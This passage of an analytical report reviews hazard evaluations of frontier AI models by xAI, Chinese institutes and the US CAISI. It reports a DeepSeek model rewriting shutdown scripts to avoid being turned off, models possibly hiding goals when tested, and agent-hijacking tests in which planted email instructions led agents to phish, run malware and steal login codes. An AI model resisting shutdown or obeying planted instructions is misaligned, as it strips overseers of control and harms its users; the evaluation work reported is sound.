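### The unnamed cyber tester

On cyberattacks, xAI wrote that Grok 4 was a significant step up from earlier models, but that "third-party testing" showed it was still less able than a human professional to carry out an attack from start to finish. xAI therefore considered its ordinary policy of refusing criminal requests sufficient. The card does not identify the third party.

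The outside tester that xAI's documents leave unnamed was almost certainly UK AISI. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on Zach Stein-Perlman's blog AI Lab Watch, reproduced a paragraph that xAI had deleted from the first version of the card on 21 or 22 August, without announcing the change or updating the card's date. The paragraph named UK AISI and gave its finding that Grok 4 fell short of professionals in a realistic test that required chaining several exploits with minimal guidance. The testing still described in xAI's documents closely matches this account.

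The deleted paragraph also said that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in creating a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models then in use. xAI wrote that the institute's results largely confirmed its own.

So an outside government body had tested Grok 4 for all three hazards, and the public learned of it from a paragraph by xAI that was online for a day or two. Stein-Perlman found the deletion somewhat suspicious but did not know the reason. It could be innocent, for instance if xAI had named the institute without its agreement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of its model tests, pools two years of results to describe trends. The deleted paragraph is xAI's second-hand summary of tests on its own model, and it contains no scores.

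### A risk judgement without a capability threshold

On the same day as the card, xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* to replace the February draft. It sets two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries from a set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio.
- The model must be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie.

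Both conditions concern the model's behavior rather than its abilities, so a model could be far better than any virologist and still meet them. The framework lists VCT, WMDP, BioLP-Bench and Cybench as ability tests but doesn't set a score for any of them.

The February draft did attach scores, and Grok 4 exceeded every one for which the card has a result, scoring four times the example figure on VCT. It would be unfair to call this a breach, because xAI had offered the numbers as examples and for models not yet in development. The numbers also make little sense as capability thresholds, since existing models had already passed several of them. In the draft's own figures, GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP biology against an example threshold of 65%. More plausibly, xAI meant them as limits for a model with its safeguards on, which would score lower because it would refuse many of the questions.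 The card doesn't include scores for Grok 4 with its safeguards on.

The new framework is also less strict about what xAI must do after a bad result. In February, xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's performance stayed within the stated thresholds, but in August it wrote that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. xAI also dropped a promise to have internal and outside teams attack the safeguards.

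The card therefore falls short of a threshold determination, although it contains parts of one. In biology, xAI measured the model's ability, gave its reasons for concern and added safeguards, as a company with a capability threshold would have done. But it had not said beforehand what level of ability would require those safeguards, so an outsider can't check whether it acted at the right point or predict how it would respond to a stronger model. In cyber, xAI compared the model with a human professional, which is closer to a threshold, but it did not commit to any particular response if a later model reached that level.

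The paragraph xAI deleted came closer to a risk determination than anything it left in the card. Helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon is roughly OpenAI's "High" threshold, and a finding of "plausible risk" resembles findings that OpenAI and Anthropic have acted on when they could not rule out danger.

It's also unclear whether Grok 4 met both of xAI's own conditions. Its MASK dishonesty rate was 43%, under the limit of 50%. The card gives no result for the restricted biology and chemistry queries, and its refusal figures come from a different and much broader set of criminal requests.

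### The dispute over the framework

Stein-Perlman's main objection concerned losing control of an AI system rather than weapons. He thought the MASK condition was close to useless as protection against this. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that lies here is following its instructions, which tells us little about whether it would pursue its own goals. A model with hidden goals could also behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. He argued that even if MASK were relevant, a 50% limit would be far too lenient.

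He also did not believe xAI's claim, which it gave no evidence for, that its security could keep a motivated non-state group from stealing its models. Theft also matters for misuse, because anyone who stole the weights could run Grok 4 without xAI's filters.

In a later addition to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman reported that xAI announced the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the framework. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%, which exceeded the framework's limit. xAI argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework contains no exception for weak models or coding models, though xAI's reasons for thinking the release was safe may be sensible.

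On misuse, Stein-Perlman thought the 1-in-20 condition was on the right track but ineffective, since it measures answers to a fixed list of questions and real users can rephrase. If each rewording of a blocked question had, for example, an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user would have a better-than-even chance of success after 14 attempts and about a 95% chance after 59. A reliable jailbreak is worse because it works every time once someone has found it. He wanted xAI to have people attack the safeguards, to publish what they found, and to plan how to detect new attacks after release.

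The best defence of xAI is that it didn't need a capability threshold in biology and chemistry. If a developer assumes that its model is dangerous and applies strong safeguards, the model's exact test score hardly matters. Stein-Perlman accepted this part of the argument, writing that for these hazards the quality of xAI's ability tests made little difference. The defence also suits Grok 4, which xAI hosts itself, better than it would suit R1. xAI also worked with SecureBio, the think tank RAND, the US standards agency NIST and the research consortium EBRC to identify the steps its filters cover, from planning an attack to laboratory methods.

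This defence depends on the safeguards rather than the ability tests, and xAI's evidence for the safeguards was weak. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of thousands of harmful requests in six languages, and no more than 1% when xAI added a jailbreak. But every request showed a clear intent to commit a crime, which a careful misuser would leave out. The topical filters would have to catch that person's requests, and the card gives no separate results for the filters. On AgentHarm, a public test of whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using software tools, Grok 4 complied with 14% of the requests without any jailbreak.

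Stein-Perlman also found that Grok 4 answered a direct request about making a chemical weapon about a week after xAI published the card. It refused the request by the time he posted on his blog. One answer can't establish a failure rate, but it suggests that the filters for chemical weapons weren't working. He suggested that xAI's test requests might be unrealistic. xAI had not replied to him.

xAI's low-risk judgement applies to Grok 4 with the safeguards it had in late August, but the public had been using the model since 9 July. Stein-Perlman wrote that it had no meaningful safeguards at launch. If so, for some weeks xAI was selling something close to the unprotected model that, according to the deleted paragraph, might plausibly help a non-expert make a weapon.

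In *AI #131 Part 2*, Mowshowitz called the card "profoundly unserious" and complained that the framework had no thresholds or veto points for deployment, but he presumed that Grok 4 was not creating any substantial catastrophic risk. Stein-Perlman considered misuse of hosted models a relatively small problem, partly because misusers could turn to open-weight models instead. Both were more worried that xAI would handle a truly dangerous model the same way.

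xAI did keep publishing model cards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, reuses the refusal test from August, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes largely similar testing in November. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was giving outside evaluators an early version of a model so that they could probe its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risk. The framework that xAI (2025) issued at the end of December still directed its safety tests at individual behaviours, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later reported that outside testers had broken Grok 4.5's safeguards for under $300.

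## July to November 2025: Chinese institutes rate DeepSeek, Grok and other models

In July 2025, while Grok 4 was on sale without a model card, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published risk ratings for 18 models from seven developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers two DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and the March version of DeepSeek-V3, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. It includes no Grok model because the laboratory closed its list on 10 July, the day after Grok 4's launch, and had not picked an earlier Grok model.

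The laboratory, a state-backed research institute, also trains its own family of models, InternLM, which it left out of the ratings. It had written the underlying framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches and advises on AI safety. Concordia AI launched its own ratings in November.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In the laboratory's scheme, a red line marks an outcome that it considers intolerable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to such an outcome. The lines create three zones, each with a consequence for release:

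- **Green:** the developer can release the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

In biology, the laboratory measured the models' ability to troubleshoot lab work with BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA. It measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP and a test that asks whether a protein is toxic. It used HarmfulQA and SOSBench, two sets of dangerous requests, to measure the models' willingness to answer questions they should refuse. The chemistry tests covered only hazardous knowledge and willingness, with two toxicity tests instead of one. The laboratory had no access to VCT, so its results do not cover practical virology.

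For cyber, it used Cybench and its own new benchmark, PACEbench. PACEbench has nine scenarios with real, known software flaws, three in which the model must find vulnerable machines on a network, two with a firewall, and one full attack through several machines in sequence.

| Test | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
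| BioLP-Bench | 20.9% | 11.4% | 45.1% | 30.3% | 38.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 76.9% | 48.1% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.3% | 84.4% | 87.7% | 87.1% | 60.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 78.9% | 77.2% | 71.8% | 75.3% | 43.3% |
| Cybench | 25.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% | None |
| PACEbench | 13.3% | 6.7% | 38.3% | 41.7% | None |
| Refusals, SOSBench biology | 50.4% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 95.6% | None |
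| Refusals, SOSBench chemistry | 61.0% | 47.6% | 83.8% | 93.9% | None |

R1's scores on two troubleshooting tests are hard to reconcile. It nearly matched the human experts on ProtocolQA, which is multiple-choice, but got little more than half their score on BioLP-Bench, which has no answer choices. OpenAI's o4-mini scored lower than R1 on ProtocolQA but more than twice as high on BioLP-Bench. A tester who had run only ProtocolQA would have called R1 the better troubleshooter. I think most people would trust BioLP-Bench more, because people troubleshooting in a laboratory don't have answers to choose from.

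The human baselines are also weak. The WMDP baselines come from two experts working without outside resources, and even Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 7B scored 13 points higher than the experts in biology and 10 points higher in chemistry.

In the cybersecurity tests, the laboratory gave each model one run at every Cybench task, with up to three guesses at the flag. Most of the tasks the models solved had taken the first human team less than 11 minutes. On PACEbench, every model failed the full attack. R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 32B broke into the first machine but could not move on to the next, and no model got past a properly configured firewall.

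The laboratory put both cyber risks and biological troubleshooting in the green zone, hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry in the yellow zone, and nothing in the red zone. The yellow ratings are precautionary. The laboratory wrote that it could not rule out that most models belonged in that zone, and that firmer claims would need detailed study of the threats.

### How R1 scored yellow

The laboratory turned each group of tests into a safety score, on which higher is better. It used the error rate for tests of ability and the refusal rate for dangerous requests, then took a plain average. In biology, R1-0528 got 13.7% of the WMDP questions and 11.6% of the protein questions wrong. It refused 84.5% of the HarmfulQA requests and 50.4% of those in SOSBench. Its safety score is therefore:

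(13.7 + 11.6 + 84.5 + 50.4) / 4 = 40.1%

The laboratory calculated the yellow line in the same way, for an imaginary model that matches the experts on WMDP, gets 80% on protein toxicity and refuses 80% of both sets of requests. That comes to 55%, so R1 falls well short. Applying the laboratory's formulas to its published scores gives these results for four of the models:

| Risk | Yellow line (lower scores are a warning) | R1-0528 | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
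|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological troubleshooting | 41.3% | 51.1% | 45.1% | 45.8% | 75.7% |
| Biological knowledge | 55% | 40.1% | 49.0% | 56.5% | 63.6% |
| Chemical knowledge | 51.3% | 38.8% | 51.1% | 47.9% | 68.1% |
| Cybench | 60% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| PACEbench | 50% | 86.7% | 61.7% | 68.3% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B meet the threshold for biological knowledge, and only Llama meets the one for chemistry. Llama 3.1 8B is among the weakest models tested and refuses nearly everything.

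In a plain average, ten points of extra refusals offset ten points of extra knowledge. Here, differences in refusal rates account for most of the differences in safety scores. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet perform about the same on the two biology knowledge tests, but Claude's safety score is 13 points higher, almost entirely because it refuses more. In chemistry, every model would have cleared the yellow line if it had refused 80% of the dangerous requests, even with the same knowledge scores.

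Saturation makes this worse because WMDP biology lowers every model's safety score by a similar amount, so the refusal tests determine the ranking. Scores on WMDP biology range only from 71.6% to 87.7%, while refusal rates on SOSBench biology range from 12.8% to 95.6%.

The SOSBench and HarmfulQA refusal tests seem to use different standards for what counts as a dangerous request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 93.9% of the chemistry requests in SOSBench but only 29.5% of those in HarmfulQA, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 75.4% and 4.2%, respectively. The laboratory called the low HarmfulQA figures critical failures, which may be too harsh if a careful model would classify many of the questions as harmless.

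For open-weight models, the refusal half of the score depends on who is running the model. If R1 refused every dangerous biology request, its safety score would rise to 56.3% and it would leave the yellow zone. If someone removed its refusals by fine-tuning, the score would fall to 6.3%. The same change would lower the score of Llama 3.1 8B, the safest model in the table, from 63.6% to 20.1%. The laboratory used the DeepSeek models through a provider's API rather than running the weights itself, so their refusal rates may partly reflect filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

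### Nearly a threshold determination

The laboratory's ratings supplied much of what DeepSeek had left out. They included levels of concern, test results, reasons and a recommended response. According to the ratings, R1 probably needed stronger safeguards in biology and chemistry but had not reached the warning level in cyber.

The laboratory proposed its numerical yellow lines only after it had seen the scores, so they do not count as capability thresholds. It called the numbers a preliminary reference and wanted proper threat modelling before anyone relied on them.

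The green ratings are also less certain than they look. The laboratory described its biology testing as "low-elicitation" and thought that more effort might have shown that the models had already passed the troubleshooting line. On cyber, it concluded that no model had crossed the yellow line, but added that it could not rule out that one had. In August, xAI reported that Grok 4 solved 43% of the Cybench tasks, above the laboratory's line of 40%. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but Grok 4, which was released the day before the laboratory's cut-off, may well have been over the line.

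The finding that no model crossed a red line has the weakest support, at least in cyber. The laboratory defined the cyber red line as the ability to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks, and wrote that current benchmarks are not comprehensive or realistic enough to test for it. It is unlikely that any of the models had this ability, but this is an inference from their failure on the full attack, which is an easier test.

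The laboratory also acknowledged that high scores do not necessarily translate into harm, citing earlier studies in which models that did well on WMDP gave people no significant advantage over an internet search. It had no power over the developers, so a yellow rating did not require DeepSeek to do anything.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025 to repeat such ratings over time. The first edition covered 15 developers, including DeepSeek, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four risk areas: biology, chemistry, cyber and loss of control over AI systems. In each area, a model gets a capability score from tests of its abilities and a safety score from tests of its safeguards. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

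Keeping the two scores visible is an improvement on the laboratory's single average, because a reader can see whether a model is safe through ignorance or through refusal. Combining them still requires a judgement about how much one offsets the other. Consider a hypothetical index that multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety:

| | Capability | Safety | Index | Index after someone removes the safeguards |
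|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 40 × 0.70 = 28 | 40 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 × 0.20 = 16 | 80 |

With its safeguards in place, model B gets a much lower risk rating than model A, despite being twice as capable. That rating is reasonable if B's developer hosts it and keeps the weights secure. If B is open-weight, the last column is a better guide to what a determined misuser could get, and B ranks as riskier than A.

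Concordia AI's first results fit this pattern. The GPT and Claude families had steadily low risk indices in all four areas, although they included some of the most capable models. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese company MiniMax rose early and then fell in biology, chemistry and cyber. Grok stood out for a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk, and Tencent's Hunyuan for a steep rise in biology risk.

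The fall in DeepSeek's risk index benefits people who use its latest model through a well-run service, but it does little to reduce misuse, since anyone can still download the earlier, riskier versions. For an open-weight family, the highest index that any version has reached matters more than the latest version's index. Concordia AI tracked the highest index reached across all the models and found that over a year it had risen by 38% in biology, 31% in cyber and 17% in chemistry.

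The underlying scores are easier to interpret than the index. The best Cybench result rose within the year from 25% to 40%, the Shanghai laboratory's yellow line. Four models beat the human baseline on BioLP-Bench, and two, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so on LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios. The best WMDP chemistry scores rose only slightly and differed little between models, so most of the variation in the chemistry index probably comes from safeguards.

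Those safeguards were mostly poor. Only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of SOSBench's biology requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. For chemistry, 30% of the models refused more than 80% of requests. Concordia AI also tried 31 jailbreak methods, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them.

In a November 2025 update on how companies and governments manage AI risks, the *International AI Safety Report* described progress in training safer models and in monitoring their outputs. The monitoring doesn't carry over when someone downloads the weights, so a safety score that includes it applies only to the hosted service.

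In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It released version 2.0 of the platform in July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may have changed the scale as well as the models, so the new figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

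### Replies, clients and official tests

DeepSeek and xAI do not appear to have replied publicly to either institute's 2025 ratings, and other researchers seem to have published little criticism of those ratings. A year later, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test one of its models.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 26 November, more than three months after the date in the model's name. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with an earlier V4 Pro, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area:

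- In cyber, the model can help people find and exploit flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- In biology, it beats human baselines on some tests and may make laboratory troubleshooting and the reading of DNA and protein sequences easier.
- In chemistry, it knows a lot but trails the strongest models in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds.

In the assessment, models' safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. A model with a safety score of 80 could therefore score 40 or less against a determined attacker. Concordia AI warned that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy.

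This is the fullest outside assessment that DeepSeek has commissioned, but it does not determine whether V4 Pro crosses a capability threshold, and DeepSeek still had not published one. V4 Pro is less capable than Kimi K3, but that does not make it safe. Testing through an API leaves out fine-tuning, so the assessment does not show the worst that someone could do with the weights.

The commission gave Concordia AI a financial tie to a company that it also rates. The two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings, which reduces the conflict of interest. Some of the findings are unflattering. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant tests to avoid being turned off, though Concordia AI warned that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test. An evaluator that hopes for more contracts still has a reason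 to be lenient, and only a record of harsh reports on paying clients would settle whether that affects its findings.

Concordia AI also has links outside China. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026. The European AI Office chose the organisation for a workshop on what to require of outside evaluators. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, argues that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. DeepSeek's decision to pay for an assessment and let Concordia AI publish it is some evidence for that.

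No Chinese regulator appears to have based a decision on either institute's ratings. CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, runs official testing separately. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expected a bad result could choose not to register, but DeepSeek and xAI could not opt out of the 2025 ratings.

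## September 2025 to May 2026: the US government tests DeepSeek and Kimi models

On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published another on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in December and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro the following May. All three evaluations measured cyber ability, but CAISI's announcements of them report no results from tests of biological or chemical hazards.

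### CAISI's mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025 and gave it new tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and to look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' models.

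In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI a narrower order to study whether leading Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, described this order in *Trump's Plan for AI* as clearly focused on the increasingly popular Chinese models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models as a separate programme and tracking US–China competition as one of CAISI's focus areas.

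(The centre has a new name again. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with almost the same list of tasks. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, reports on the executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence".)

This mandate affects which models' test results become public. CAISI has agreements with leading American labs that give it privileged access to their models, and it shares its test results with the labs confidentially so that they can improve their safeguards. It publishes its reports on Chinese models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without hazard results, as DeepSeek had done with R1, but CAISI's September evaluation compared DeepSeek only with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

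The mandate also favours comparisons between countries, which are more useful to someone choosing a supplier or following the AI race than to someone who wants to know whether a downloadable model could help a novice attack a hospital's network. Answering that question would require a capability threshold, and CAISI did not set one in any of the three evaluations.

### DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

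NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares the three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best US model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.

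In December, CAISI republished the cyber scores alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking. Both sets of scores come from Cybench, which xAI and the Shanghai laboratory also used, and CVE-Bench, a set of tasks built on publicly catalogued flaws in real software.

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
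| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7% | 16.7% |

DeepSeek was well behind GPT-5 but improving fast. Its Cybench score more than doubled between R1 in January and V3.1 in August. V3.1 scored 40%, which is exactly the Shanghai laboratory's yellow line. That comparison is rough, because the laboratory had measured R1-0528 at 25.0%, while CAISI got 35.5% from the same model with a different set-up.

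The gpt-oss results are the hardest to reconcile with the official account. Anyone can download gpt-oss, as they can the DeepSeek models, and it scored higher than all of them on both cyber tests. If the concern is what a criminal could run without supervision, the American model was more capable than DeepSeek's in September 2025, at least on these tests.

CAISI also ran two kinds of security test. One was agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow such instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, R1 tried to steal two-factor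 login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. These results are a good reason not to let a DeepSeek agent read your email, but hijacking harms the person using the model, which is a different problem from misuse by that person.

The jailbreak test is closer to misuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the US reference models responded to 8%. DeepSeek's own report that month had a similar figure for R1's bare weights, which gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. The finding is probably right, since DeepSeek and the US government got similar results despite having opposing interests in how safe the model looked. Neither result measures how capable the model is of helping with such requests.

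The remaining findings had little to do with hazards. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did, and downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results.

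### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its test results on 12 December. CAISI ran eight capability benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, plus a censorship test in four languages. It published no jailbreak or hijacking results for this model.

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The table above gives reason to doubt the cyber part of that judgement. Kimi matched V3.1 on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench it scored nearly 14 points higher and overtook gpt-oss. If CVE-Bench, which is built on real software flaws, is a better guide to misuse than Cybench's competition puzzles, this was a substantial step for open-weight models. CAISI acknowledged in the same summary that Kimi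 had improved on the previous open-weight frontier.

Few people seemed to be using the model. A month after release, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Low use limits the release's immediate effect but is weak reassurance about misuse, because a determined attacker needs only one copy.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on servers it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains.

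| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
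| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

The cyber result comes from one benchmark, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI took from an Arizona State University training platform. V4 Pro solved about as many as GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and fewer than half as many as GPT-5.5. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only a subset of the challenges and used a statistical model to estimate its score on the full set, so its 32% score is less certain than the other figures.

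CAISI no longer reported Cybench or CVE-Bench scores, so there is no direct way to see how much DeepSeek's cyber ability had grown since V3.1. CAISI had a decent reason to want harder tests, since GPT-5 had already scored 73.5% on Cybench. But an outsider tracking the hazard would most want to know how much DeepSeek had improved on a fixed cyber test.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare their costs. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Lower costs also matter for misuse, because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts.

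### Science questions are not hazard tests

Like R1's GPQA score, the science scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help with weapons. FrontierScience uses olympiad and PhD-level problems, and two of the tests in the Kimi evaluation, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, cover general knowledge. None of these tests measures whether a model can help someone acquire, make or spread a biological or chemical agent. A model with a very low GPQA score would probably be little help with weapons, but every model in these tables scores above that level.

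The September announcement does not name all 19 benchmarks, but its findings include nothing on biological or chemical ability. The Kimi and V4 Pro evaluations list all their capability tests, and neither list has one. (CAISI did include sensitive biology questions in its July 2026 assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to measure compliance and detail rather than accuracy.)

This is odd for an agency whose mandate names biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI seems to have had access to suitable tests, since by March 2026 its partners included SecureBio, which co-created VCT, under a type of agreement that can cover private benchmarks. The more likely explanation is that the government keeps such results to itself. NIST's presentation describes a separate line of "national security evaluations" in cyber, chemistry and biology. CAISI coordinates these with the energy and homeland security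 departments, the National Security Agency and others, and the findings go to government partners. Officials may therefore know how V4 Pro does on a virology test, even though the public doesn't.

### How item response theory works

CAISI summarized V4 Pro's results as a single score, 800, using a method inspired by item response theory. Psychologists developed the theory to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together, because a student's percentage depends on how hard the exam was, and a question's difficulty can be judged only by which students got it right.

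CAISI scores models like students taking a test, with benchmark tasks as the questions. It finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit a grid of results. A task is rated hard if only strong models solve it, and solving hard tasks raises a model's estimated ability. The V4 Pro analysis used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, such as SWE-Bench Verified, could not dominate the others.

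In the version CAISI uses, each model has one ability, *A*, and each task has one difficulty, *D*. On CAISI's scale, the chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *A*)/400))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10, so 200 points multiply them by the square root of 10, about 3.2, which CAISI rounded to 3 in May. Odds are successes per failure, so 400 extra points raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

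GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which is 460 points above V4 Pro. That gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. Take a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, with odds of 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 9, or 61%. The same calculation for other models gives:

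| V4 Pro (800) | GPT-5.4 mini (749) | Claude Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1,260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 43% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 87% | 97% | 99% |

The gap matters most on tasks that are hard for the weaker model and almost disappears on easy ones. Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which is why none in CAISI's table shows V4 Pro at 50% and GPT-5.5 at 93%. On a test with half its tasks from the first row and half from the last, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 80%, which is close to their scores on ARC-AGI-2.

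The method is weak for hazard testing because it assumes a single underlying ability. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, but trailed it by 14 points in cyber. A single score can't show such differences. Two models could both score 800 even if one was excellent at mathematics but unable to hack and the other was the reverse, and only the second would worry a security agency. Cyber accounts for a fifth of the weight in V4 Pro's overall score. By July CAISI was fitting a separate cyber scale, which is a clear improvement.

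### Eight months or four

CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. In its own technical report, DeepSeek rated the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

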